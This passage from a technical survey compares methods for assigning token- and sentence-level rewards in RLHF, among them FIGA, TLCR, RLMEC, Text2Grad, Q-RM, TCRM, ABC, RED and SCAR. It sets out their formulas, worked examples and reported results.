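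Without this filter, FIGA's average over seven measures fell from 34.9 to 28.1, probably because the second term has no lower limit. The model can keep reducing the loss by pushing the probability of an already improbable token towards zero, whereas the loss in TWA levels off there. Even with the filter, penalties raised the average only from 34.2 to 34.9.

Guo and colleagues also had ChatGPT score the importance of each word directly. In versions without penalties, this method averaged 31.4 and 31.6, compared with 34.2 for edit distance. ChatGPT's corrections apparently identified the important words better than its ratings did.

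FIGA's result is less clear. It averaged 34.9, compared with 31.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but about three quarters of that lead came from one truthfulness test. When the TLCR team ran FIGA on their own data, it scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, about the same as DPO.

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used the edits to train a token-level reward model. Claude 2 edited each rejected response without seeing the preferred one. The reward model was trained on the original and edited responses with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the average of a response's token rewards as its score. If the shared tokens have the same rewards in both responses, the Sydney and Canberra scores differ by $(r_{\text{Canberra}} - r_{\text{Sydney}})/5$, and training can only push those two rewards apart. Xu and colleagues assume this equality but do not enforce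 it, so part of the score difference could still come from the full stop.

The averaging also leaves the effect of length undetermined. Adding a constant $c$ to every token reward shifts both averages by $c$ and doesn't change the loss. PPO, however, adds up token rewards, so the total for a 5-token answer changes by $5c$ and the total for a 100-token answer by $100c$. The same preference data can therefore support a reward that favours long answers (if $c$ is positive) or short ones (if $c$ is negative).

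Claude preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.6% of the time. Training on the same edits with a response-level reward gave 51.2%, and ordinary PPO gave 46.5%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the token rewards made no measurable contribution, and nearly all the improvement over ordinary PPO came from the edited data. With token rewards, PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four.

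This conflicts with TLCR's control, in which edited data made ordinary PPO worse. TLCR trained all its policies on the same dataset, while Xu and colleagues took the 46.5% from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap they report. The editing models also differed, and only GPT-4 was given the preferred responses.

A third ablation is closer to the result of Xu and colleagues. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLMEC, a method for problems with known solutions. Claude 2 finds the first wrong step in a solution and rewrites the solution with few changes. A smaller model learns to do the same, and the reward for each original token is the probability this model gives it, minus 0.5. In wrong solutions, RLMEC limits the reward to between −0.1 and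 0. If the rewriting model gave *Sydney* a probability of 0.02, the raw value of −0.48 would become −0.1, and tokens it would keep would earn 0.

RLMEC also trains the policy to imitate the rewritten solutions, and these examples of right answers seem to have helped it far more than the token rewards, which locate its mistakes. Without imitation, a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 58.15% to 7.35%. Chen and colleagues attribute this fall to the difficulty of finding a correct solution among so many possible ones from rewards alone. Keeping imitation but replacing the token rewards with response-level ones gave 58.38%. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, token rewards raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

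### Asking for spans directly

In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model during PPO to mark the good and bad spans in each new response, which avoids both revisions and a trained token scorer. They first called the method DRLC and later RELC. The prompt describes the task and usually includes three worked examples. Tokens in good spans get 1 and tokens in bad spans get −1, multiplied by a weight between 0.1 and 0.5. The last token still gets the ordinary response-level reward. With a weight of 0.2, *Sydney* gets −0.2 and the full stop gets the response-level reward of −2, for a total of −2.2. DRLC therefore also changes the total, though the original reward still makes up most of it here.

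When GPT-3.5 marked the spans for a GPT-2 policy, the worst of 25 continuations had an average toxicity of 0.133, compared with 0.218 for ordinary PPO. In a separate comparison, DRLC reached 0.050 and the sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues reached 0.081.

Cao and colleagues checked that the location of the marks mattered by giving rewards to the same share of tokens at random. This did not improve on ordinary PPO. The result is better evidence that location matters than most of the edit-based studies provide, but toxicity is a favourable case because it often comes from a few words that a language model can easily recognise.

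*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) adds a written explanation to the labels. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and then uses the critique to quote the good and poor spans. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce the critique and the spans. During PPO, each token gets a reward of 1 if it is in a good span, −1 if it is in a poor span, and 0 otherwise.

*Text2Grad* (ICLR 2026) reports gains on three kinds of task. On code, its policy solved 66.1% of problems on average, against 62.5% for PPO and 61.0% for DPO. When GPT-4o labelled spans without first reasoning and writing a critique, the figure dropped to 59.2%, below both PPO and DPO. The version without critiques also did worse than both on AlpacaEval, a test of general questions.

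Wang and colleagues found that labelling more tokens in summaries lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary. Training with marked spans, which covered about 30% of tokens, gave a score of 0.291, while dense labels on about 70% gave 0.196. PPO reached 0.262. Many of the extra labels fell on function words, so the policy received rewards for tokens that had little to do with quality.

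### What remains to pay for

The labels themselves now cost almost nothing. Guo and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's revisions of 17,333 responses cost $21.45, or about an eighth of a cent each. At the $1.65 per answer that Wu and colleagues paid, having people mark errors in the same number of responses would cost about $28,600. But most of the methods still need input from people or an existing dataset, as the table shows.

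| Method | Labeller | Guidance for the labeller | Scorer needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TLCR* | GPT-4 | Preferred response | Trained discriminator |
| FIGA (Guo and colleagues) | ChatGPT | Reference response | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude 2 | Editing instructions only | Trained token-level reward model |
| RLMEC (Chen and colleagues) | Claude 2 | Correct solution | Trained rewriting model |
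| DRLC (Cao and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 | Task description and examples | The labeller itself |
| Text2Grad (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Instructions to reason and critique first | Trained critique-writing model |

PPO with a trained scorer need not take more memory than ordinary PPO. TLCR's discriminator replaces the response-level reward model, so PPO still uses four models. Text2Grad's reward model also replaces the usual one, but it has to write a critique of every response, which takes more computation than producing a number. DRLC avoids training a scorer but needs a call to the labeller for every response, and Cao and colleagues warn that delays in reaching a model over the internet can slow training. They also used Llama 2 as both policy and labeller, which removes the need for a stronger model but still requires the extra calls.

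The labeller's mistakes carry over into the rewards, and using edit distance to assign labels introduces more. Suppose a response contains "Sydney is the capital" and GPT-4 corrects it to "Sydney is not the capital". The only change is an insertion, so *not* gets a positive label and every token of the false sentence stays neutral. TLCR's discriminator also marked down *samoosa*, which the team attributes to a spelling error, although it is a normal spelling in South Africa.

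TLCR reports that its discriminator predicted 81.4% of token labels correctly and takes this as evidence that the discriminator matches human preferences. But those labels came from GPT-4's revisions of held-out responses, so the figure measures how well a 7-billion-parameter model imitates GPT-4. If GPT-4 had removed a correct fact, penalising that fact would have counted as a correct prediction. Minimal revisions also leave most tokens neutral, which could make high accuracy easier to reach if neutral tokens are included in the score.

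Text2Grad's reward model agreed with human annotations 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. On general questions, however, it found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had labelled negative, and only 46% of the tokens it marked as negative had that label. One possible explanation is that the same answer can reasonably be marked in more than one way. Wang and colleagues argue that missing an error does less harm than marking a false one, because a missed error only leaves a token without a reward. If so, the 46% figure is more worrying than the 22%.

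Labels also go out of date as the policy changes. The TLCR team lists this as a limitation, since the discriminator is trained on a fixed dataset but has to score responses that differ from that data. DRLC labels each new response, but its labeller stays the same, and Cao and colleagues expect labelling to become harder as the policy improves.

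## Training a token-level reward model from whole-response preferences

Several methods train a token-level reward model using only preferences between whole responses, which developers already collect. This avoids the cost of labelling tokens, but developers still have to train the reward model. Because a preference constrains only the total score of each response, these methods also need an assumption about how to divide that total among the tokens.

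### Choosing how token scores combine

The most direct approach gives every token a score, combines the scores into one number per response, and trains the scorer until those numbers agree with the observed ranking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, did this with token scores between 0 and 1. For $K$ responses ranked from best to worst, with combined scores $e_1, \dots, e_K$, they maximised

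$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp(e_i)}$$

This is the probability of picking the best response from all of them, then the second best from the rest, and so on. With two responses, it is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Averaging the token scores avoids the bias towards length that comes from adding them up. A sum of positive scores favours longer responses, as TLCR's positive-only rewards did. If each of the five tokens in the Canberra answer scored 0.8, the total would be 4. To rank that answer above a 40-token rambling one, training would have to push the longer answer's tokens below 0.1 on average, simply because there are more of them.

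Yang and colleagues also tried a soft maximum, for tasks where one key token matters more than several mediocre ones. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

$$e = \beta \log \sum_t \exp(r_t / \beta)$$

At their setting of $\beta = 2$, the soft maximum hardly acts as a maximum. Five tokens scoring 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give 3.46, while five tokens scoring 0.2 each give 3.42. It also grows so strongly with length that 40 tokens scoring 0 get a higher value (7.38) than five tokens scoring 1 (4.22). The soft minimum, their fourth option, has the opposite bias, towards short responses.

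On news summaries, the average did best. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, was 40.94, compared with 40.78 for the soft minimum, 40.70 for the sum, 39.98 for the soft maximum and 39.16 for PPO. According to Yang and colleagues, the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords seldom make a good summary. Its length bias may also have contributed, though the soft minimum has a length bias too and did well.

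All four versions beat PPO, and the gain seems to come from scoring individual tokens. When Yang and colleagues trained with a response-level version of the same learned reward, the results were not significantly better than those of the earlier methods and were sometimes much worse. However, the preferences in this experiment came from an automatic text-quality measure, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works with noisy human labels.

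None of the four formulas determines whether *Sydney* or the full stop after it gets the low score. Other training examples help because good answers also end in full stops. Giving *Sydney* the low score is therefore a simpler way for a scorer that generalises to fit the data, although the loss does not require it.

The reward model also needs updating as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues retrained it on fresh responses only during the first half of policy training, which used 25% to 30% less computation than retraining throughout. Retraining helped when the policy started out weak and made less difference for summaries. Their automatic measure could rank the fresh responses at no cost, but a developer relying on human preferences would have to pay for new ones at each retraining.

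### Learning the value of each possible token

A token can also be scored by the reward it leads to. In reinforcement learning, the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the running example, if the policy always chooses well afterwards, *The*, *capital* and *is* each have a value of 1, because the right city can still follow. *Sydney* and the full stop after it each have a value of −2.

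*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) introduces a scorer of this kind, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM). It takes a partial response and a candidate next token and outputs a number $Z(s,a)$. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities over the vocabulary $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\phi(s,a) = \frac{\exp Z(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \exp Z(s,a')}$$

If $Z$ were exactly the action value and *Canberra* and *Sydney* were the only candidates, $\phi$ would be 0.95 for *Canberra* and 0.05 for *Sydney*. $\phi$ is called a discriminative policy because it only has to score tokens, not generate text. Earlier token-level reward models took their scores from a language model's generation probabilities, and the paper argues that using one model for both scoring and generation can make training unstable and credit inaccurate.

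Q-RM is trained to find the best discriminative policy for a set of preference data. The paper shows that the resulting scores are linearly related to the optimal action values, so in theory preferences between whole responses are enough to learn those values. Each value already includes the reward for everything that follows, so the values can't be treated like ordinary token rewards. Adding them up for the Canberra answer would give 5, although the answer is worth only 1. The useful information is the drop from 1 to −2 at *Sydney*.

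The reported gains are large, at least in mathematics. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* reports that, with PPO, Q-RM raised the average share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.85 points over a reward model that scores only outcomes, and by 4.56 points over an earlier kind of token-level reward model. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, the gains over the same two models were 4.70 and 5.73 points. Policy training with Q-RM converged 12 times faster than with the outcome reward model on GSM8K, and 11 times faster than with a step-level reward model on MATH, a set of harder problems. A developer has to weigh this speed against the need to train Q-RM, which is a separate network from the policy.

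### Making every partial response predict the final score

An ordinary reward model already produces a number after every token, since it reads text in the order the policy writes it. Developers use only the last number because the training loss doesn't constrain the others. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM) to make the earlier numbers useful.

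TCRM defines what the score should be after each token. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the score of the finished response, the target is

$$r_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_K \mid x, y_{\le k} \,\big]$$

which is the average final score over all the ways the response might continue. In the running example, the targets match the outputs of an accurate value model: 0 after "The capital is" and −2 after *Sydney*.

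The credit for a token is then the change in score it causes, $r_k - r_{k-1}$, with 0 as the score of an empty response. These changes add up to the final score, so using them as token rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

To reach the target, Nikulkov adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k} \big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

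Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats the bracketed quantity as a constant, so training moves the earlier score towards the later one and leaves the later one alone. The lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1. Both terms apply to the preferred and the rejected response.

The lookahead term works because an average minimises squared error. If three training responses begin "The capital is" and end with scores of 1, 1 and −2, the number with the smallest total squared distance from them is their mean, 0.

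The smoothness term produces the same result one token at a time. The score after *Sydney* moves towards the score after the full stop, −2. The score after *is* then moves towards the average score over the possible next tokens. Without the stop-gradient, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. The score after *Sydney* would then be −1, leaving half the penalty on the full stop.

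Both terms are based on standard ways to train a value model. One compares the prediction at each partial response with the reward that eventually arrived (a Monte Carlo target), and the other compares it with the prediction one step later (a temporal-difference target). When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, replacing that reward with the reward model's own final score turns the first method into $L_{\text{look}}$ and the second into $L_{\text{smooth}}$. TCRM is therefore a reward model that has also learned the value model's task, using responses from a preference dataset instead of the policy's own.

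### What the scores capture halfway through

Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. One test measured how often the model could pick the better response when given only the first half of each response, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Base model | Ordinary, first half | TCRM, first half | Ordinary, whole response | TCRM, whole response |
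|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The ordinary models' accuracy was close to chance at the halfway point, and their scores were unstable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next, compared with about 0.25 for TCRM. Using the ordinary models' score changes as token rewards would mostly mean training on noise.

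On the Llama model, with the same weights as the main experiments, the smoothness term alone raised first-half accuracy from 53.4% to 61.1%, and the lookahead term alone raised it to 77.9%. Much larger weights made the final score less accurate, and accuracy on whole responses fell to 72.8% with a lookahead weight of 1.

Nikulkov also adapted TC-λ, which Maystre and colleagues had applied to text classification. The method pulls each score towards a smoothed average of later scores. On every base model where Nikulkov tried both methods, TC-λ's first-half accuracy was 2 to 14 points below TCRM's, but the two were about equally accurate on whole responses. Implicit process reward models, which derive token scores from generation probabilities, were more accurate than TCRM halfway through responses on three of the seven base models, but 6 to 11 points less accurate than ordinary reward models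 on whole responses.

The main dataset makes TCRM look somewhat better than it is. When Nikulkov trained and tested the Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy was 66.1% for first halves and 72.5% for whole responses. First-half accuracy was 58.0% when the model was trained on the main dataset and tested on Anthropic's. In any case, ranking two half-responses correctly is much easier than giving each token the right credit.

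In one example, a model asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. TCRM's score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as later numbers were correct. In another, a model asked for the capital of Italy answered "It is Rome", and the score fell over the first two words and recovered fully at *Rome*. The reward model gives direct answers higher scores, so an answer that starts with filler is less likely to end with a top score, even if the filler isn't a mistake.

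Nikulkov's tests show that the scores only approximate the target. When the score midway through a response was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the model was not using all the information already in the text. The score also often jumped at the end marker, so part of the credit still falls on the last token, which is the problem token-level rewards are supposed to solve.

### One model for reward and value

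PPO normally loads a reward model and a separate value model. Since TCRM approximates both, Nikulkov tried using one frozen copy as both. A second version kept the frozen reward model and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to turn it into the value model. The policy and the reward model were both based on Llama 3.1 8B, and the experiments ran on eight GPUs.

| Value model | Peak GPU memory | Time per training step |
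|---|---|---|
| Separate model, trained as usual | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with a trained adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| Frozen TCRM | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

The frozen version used 27% less memory and took 19% less time per step. Nearly all of these savings came from having no value model to update. The adapter saved as much memory but no time, and Nikulkov attributes the lack of speedup to an inefficient implementation.

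A value model initialised from an ordinary reward model needs 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, and the policy learns from poor estimates until then. TCRM avoids this problem because it is accurate from the start. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the value model trained did not work as well, because it wasted the data from those steps.

The resulting policy was about as good as one trained with ordinary PPO, though the evidence is stronger for the adapter version. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge of answers to 1,000 prompts, the adapter version won 33.7% of comparisons and ordinary PPO won 34.3%. In most of the rest, the verdict depended on which answer came first. The evidence for the frozen version, which is the one that saves time, is a comparable score from another reward model.

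These experiments are a weak test of TCRM's token-level credit. Nikulkov set PPO's $\lambda$ to 1, so even a perfect value model would leave *The* and *Sydney* with the same penalty in a single bad answer. A lower $\lambda$ would use the changes in predicted value from token to token, but would also expose the policy to errors in them. For the frozen version, Nikulkov also had to move the penalty for drifting from the reference model out of the reward and into the loss, because the value model would otherwise have to predict future penalties too.

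### Is a token too small to score?

Some researchers conclude that a token is the wrong unit for a reward, because people form preferences about claims, instructions and tone, and a token such as *the* or a fragment of a word has little meaning by itself. Yang and colleagues partly adopted this view in a 2025 update. They report that token rewards worked well when scaled up to PPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring 49.3 on the Arena-Hard benchmark against 36.6 for response-level rewards. But they also treat tokens as too fine a unit and score longer segments, each with a complete meaning.

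*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) assigns a reward to each sentence. A separate pretrained segmenter model finds the sentence boundaries, because punctuation rules fail on decimals and code. The reward for a sentence is the reward model's score after it minus the score before it, as in TCRM, but the method doesn't require the intermediate scores to predict the final one. The response's score is a weighted sum of the sentence rewards, and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to that score.

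The weights determine how training divides credit between sentences. Suppose the scores are 0 before the response, −1 after its first sentence and 2 after its second, so the sentence rewards are −1 and 3. With equal weights, the middle score cancels, and the result is an ordinary response-level reward model. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted sum of the rewards is 2.2, and lowering the middle score would raise it. If people preferred this response, training would lower the middle score and shift credit to the second sentence. If they rejected it, training would shift more of the blame to that sentence. Two small extra output layers learn the weights by comparing each partial response with the whole.

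On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the sentence-level model beat a response-level one by 2.7 points on average. Policies trained with the sentence-level model also beat the baselines on AlpacaEval. RewardBench tests only the combined score, so the first result is evidence that the reward model is better, but not that it credits the right sentences. The additional networks need little compute, but the segmenter has to process every new response during reinforcement learning.

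### Dividing the reward by sentence, then by token

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that assigning credit very finely can do harm. A reward model's score is a noisy estimate of what people want, and concentrating it on a few tokens can amplify the noise. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and divides its score in two stages.

The first stage measures how much each sentence matters. It deletes a single word from a sentence, scores the altered response and repeats this up to three times per sentence. A regression then produces a vector estimating which changes in the sentence's meaning affect the reward. The method splits the score among the sentences by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their utilities, a rule from bargaining theory. A sentence's utility is high when its vector points the same way as a weighted combination of all the vectors.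 Because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, the rule avoids leaving any sentence with almost no utility. However, deleting a word often breaks the grammar, so a change in score may reflect the broken sentence more than the missing content.

In the second stage, a small allocation network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It learns during PPO, alongside the policy. PPO's signal for token $t$ becomes

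$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

where $A$ is the signal for the whole response, $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and clip limits extreme ratios. This $\lambda$ sets the strength of the token-level adjustment and is unrelated to PPO's own. With $A = -2$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 60% of the share on *Sydney*, that token gets −4 and the other four get −1.5 each, provided no ratio exceeds the limit.

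Shares are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the reward for the whole response. A correct sentence in a rejected answer is still penalised, though less heavily. The allocation network also has no training target for correct credit. Stability did not improve when Chen and colleagues trained the network in advance and froze it. They conclude that the benefit comes more from bounding the adjustments than from what the network learns.

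They trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's responses in about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, and PPO's in 36.5%. In comparisons with the token-level method of Chan and colleagues, it preferred the new method's responses in 51.5% and the older method's in 38.0%.

Comparisons with simpler versions give mixed evidence that sentences are the better unit. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method beat a sentence-only version by 19 points and a token-only version by about 7, which suggests tokens are more useful. With a reward model as judge, the gaps were about 5 and 9 points, which favours sentences.

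The case for sentence-level credit rests more on stability. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.0013 between measurements with sentence-only credit and 0.0062 with token-only credit, but the reported spread was several times larger than either figure. In an illustrative run at about three times the usual learning rate, two token-level methods drifted far from the reference model, and their rewards fell below zero and stayed there for much of training. The two-stage method did not collapse in that run. This suggests that token-level methods can fail at high learning rates, but a single run cannot show how common such failures are.

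The additional stability takes much more computation. A ten-sentence response can need 30 more queries to the reward model, and each training step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for ordinary PPO and 13.2 for the method of Chan and colleagues. The allocation network accounts for little of the extra computation. Chen and colleagues also caution that sentences may be poor units for mathematical proofs and code, where correctness depends on how the steps fit together.

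## Dividing an existing reward model's score among the tokens

A reward model computes attention weights and an internal representation of every token in order to produce a score, but developers usually discard everything except the score. Several methods divide the score among the tokens by using this discarded information or by querying the same model again. They need no new labels and leave the reward model unchanged. However, the reward model was not trained to make these quantities measure each token's credit, so each method has to assume that they do.

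### Attention weights

Attention-Based Credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues introduced, relies on a standard part of the transformer, the architecture behind most language and reward models. In each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a token by averaging information from the tokens up to that point, and the attention weights say how much each one counts. The score comes from the last token's representation. ABC therefore takes that token's attention weights in the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, its reward is

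$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}(t=T)\,R(x,y)$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how much of the score ABC spreads over the response. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and the attention weights for the Sydney answer were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, ABC would divide its score of −2 into −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −1.2 and −0.2. The reward model already computes these weights when it scores the response, so ABC doesn't need to run it again.

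Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with an even split, which spreads the reward across the tokens regardless of which ones mattered. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | ABC | Ordinary PPO | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries (6-billion-parameter model) | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
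| Dialogue (7-billion-parameter model) | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

For film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in less than half the steps. In dialogue, ABC gained 0.77 points and the even split gained 0.66, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward rather than from the attention weights. An automatic judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time, but that comparison left out the even split.

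*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that attention was never designed to measure credit, and that researchers disagree about whether it explains a model's output. ABC also uses only the last layer's attention, after earlier layers have moved information between tokens. By then the full stop's representation may include the fact that the answer named Sydney, so heavy attention to the full stop could be a response to the city. Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts of a response can therefore receive the same treatment.

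Li, Li and colleagues (2024) got worse results with ABC in *RED*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Nectar, a dataset of questions with ranked answers, and the average reward was 1.46 with ordinary PPO and −0.43 with ABC. ABC also did worse than PPO with the newer Llama 3. Its reward was lower on summaries too, but for the older model, GPT-4 preferred ABC's summaries to the starting model's 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for PPO's.

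### Does ABC amount to reward shaping?

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC cannot change the best policy because it is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the attention on the tokens so far. But a potential may depend only on the text so far, and both the score and the attention depend on the finished response. With the weights above, the potential after "The capital is" would be −0.6 if the answer then named Sydney and 0.3 if it named Canberra. Their potential also equals the whole score at the end of the response, where a potential has to be zero.

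The conclusion about the best policy still holds for the formula above, because the token rewards add up to the original score. The proof uses a version that adds the attention rewards to the score instead of replacing the score with them. This doubles each response's total reward, which doesn't change the ranking of responses but halves the relative weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

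ABC also conflicts with how PPO assigns credit. PPO gives each token credit only for rewards that come after it, which is normally safe because a token can't affect earlier rewards. But under ABC, later tokens change how much of the score goes to earlier ones.

Suppose a response that begins "The capital is" can end in two ways. The first ending scores 1 and puts 30% of the attention on the first three tokens, so the later tokens receive a reward of 0.7. The second scores 0.9 but puts only 10% of the attention there, so the later tokens receive 0.81. PPO would learn to prefer the second ending, even though its score is lower. Because the token rewards add up to the response's score, the best policy still has the highest expected reward, but PPO's updates won't necessarily move towards it. The effect may be small with real attention weights, but the proof doesn't rule it out. It can arise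 in any method that uses the finished response to divide the score.

### Differences between prefix scores

RED (reward redistribution) avoids this problem because each token's reward depends only on the text so far. It scores every prefix, meaning the response up to a given token, and rewards the token for the change:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Suppose the reward model gives the five prefixes of the Sydney answer scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, −1.8 and −2.0, starting from 0.

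| | The | capital | is | Sydney | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | |
| RED reward | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |

A single pass is enough for all five scores, because an ordinary reward model can already produce a number after every token.

RED actually starts from the reward model's score for the prompt alone. If that score were 0.5 instead of 0, *The* would get −0.4 and the total would be −2.5. The total shifts by the same amount for every response to the prompt, so the best policy doesn't change. Unlike ABC, RED is a true case of potential-based shaping, with the prefix score as the potential.

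This also limits what RED can do. With shaped rewards, the value model learns to predict $V - \Phi$ instead of $V$, where $\Phi$ is the prefix score. Once it does so accurately, the prefix scores cancel:

$$r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \big[V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \delta_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, so the result is the same $\delta_t$ that PPO uses without RED. RED can therefore help only while the value model is still inaccurate, and only if the prefix scores predict the final score reasonably well.

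Ordinary reward models often fail that condition. Most of those Nikulkov tested were close to chance on half-finished responses, so a drop of 2 points at *Sydney* could reflect a judgement about the city or just noise. Even a reliable prefix score may be misleading if the reward model treats the prefix as a finished answer. It should then rate "The capital is" poorly, and the next token would earn credit just for completing the sentence.

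Li and colleagues nevertheless report higher rewards than ordinary PPO for all three models they trained on Nectar. They also had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those the model gave before reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Average reward, PPO | Average reward, RED | GPT-4 wins / losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins / losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
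| Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

GPT-4's verdicts show a clear improvement only for the oldest model. For the other two, RED produced more wins but also more losses, so the margin between them hardly changed (from 12.5 to 13 points for Llama 3, and from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen2.5).

In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the normal variation within a response, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. RED still earned more reward than ordinary PPO. They conclude that the division doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. But the result could also mean that much of RED's gain comes from something other than crediting the right tokens, as the even split's gain did in Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment.

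### Shapley values over segments

A more direct way to measure what part of a response contributed is to remove it and score what's left. The answer depends on what else is missing, though. Removing one of two identical warnings may hardly change the score, and removing both may ruin it. SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) handles this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It adds the segments of a response in every possible order and gives each one its average effect on the score. For segment $i$ of $N$,

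$$c_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all segments, $S$ is a subset that leaves out segment $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the segments in $S$ are present. SCAR sets $v$ to 0 when no segments are present.

Suppose the Sydney answer is split into two segments, "The capital is" and "Sydney.", with invented scores of 0.2 for "The capital is" alone, −1 for "Sydney." alone and −2 for both. If "The capital is" is added first, it contributes 0.2 and "Sydney." contributes −2.2. If "Sydney." is added first, each contributes −1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of −0.4 for "The capital is" and −1.6 for "Sydney.", which add up to −2. Shapley values always add up to the full score, so SCAR keeps the total. It assigns each segment's credit to the segment's last token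 and can mix in some of the original end-of-response reward.

The number of scores doubles with each additional segment, because each segment can be present or absent. Ten segments have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and twenty have over a million. Cao, Zhang and colleagues limit the number of segments by using single tokens for very short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones and sentences for long ones.

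They also approximate the Shapley value with the Owen value, which arranges the segments into groups. To measure a segment's contribution, they try different combinations within its group but include or exclude every other group as a whole. For ten segments in two groups of five, 124 combinations would be enough. That is still much more computation per response than the single pass that ABC and RED need.

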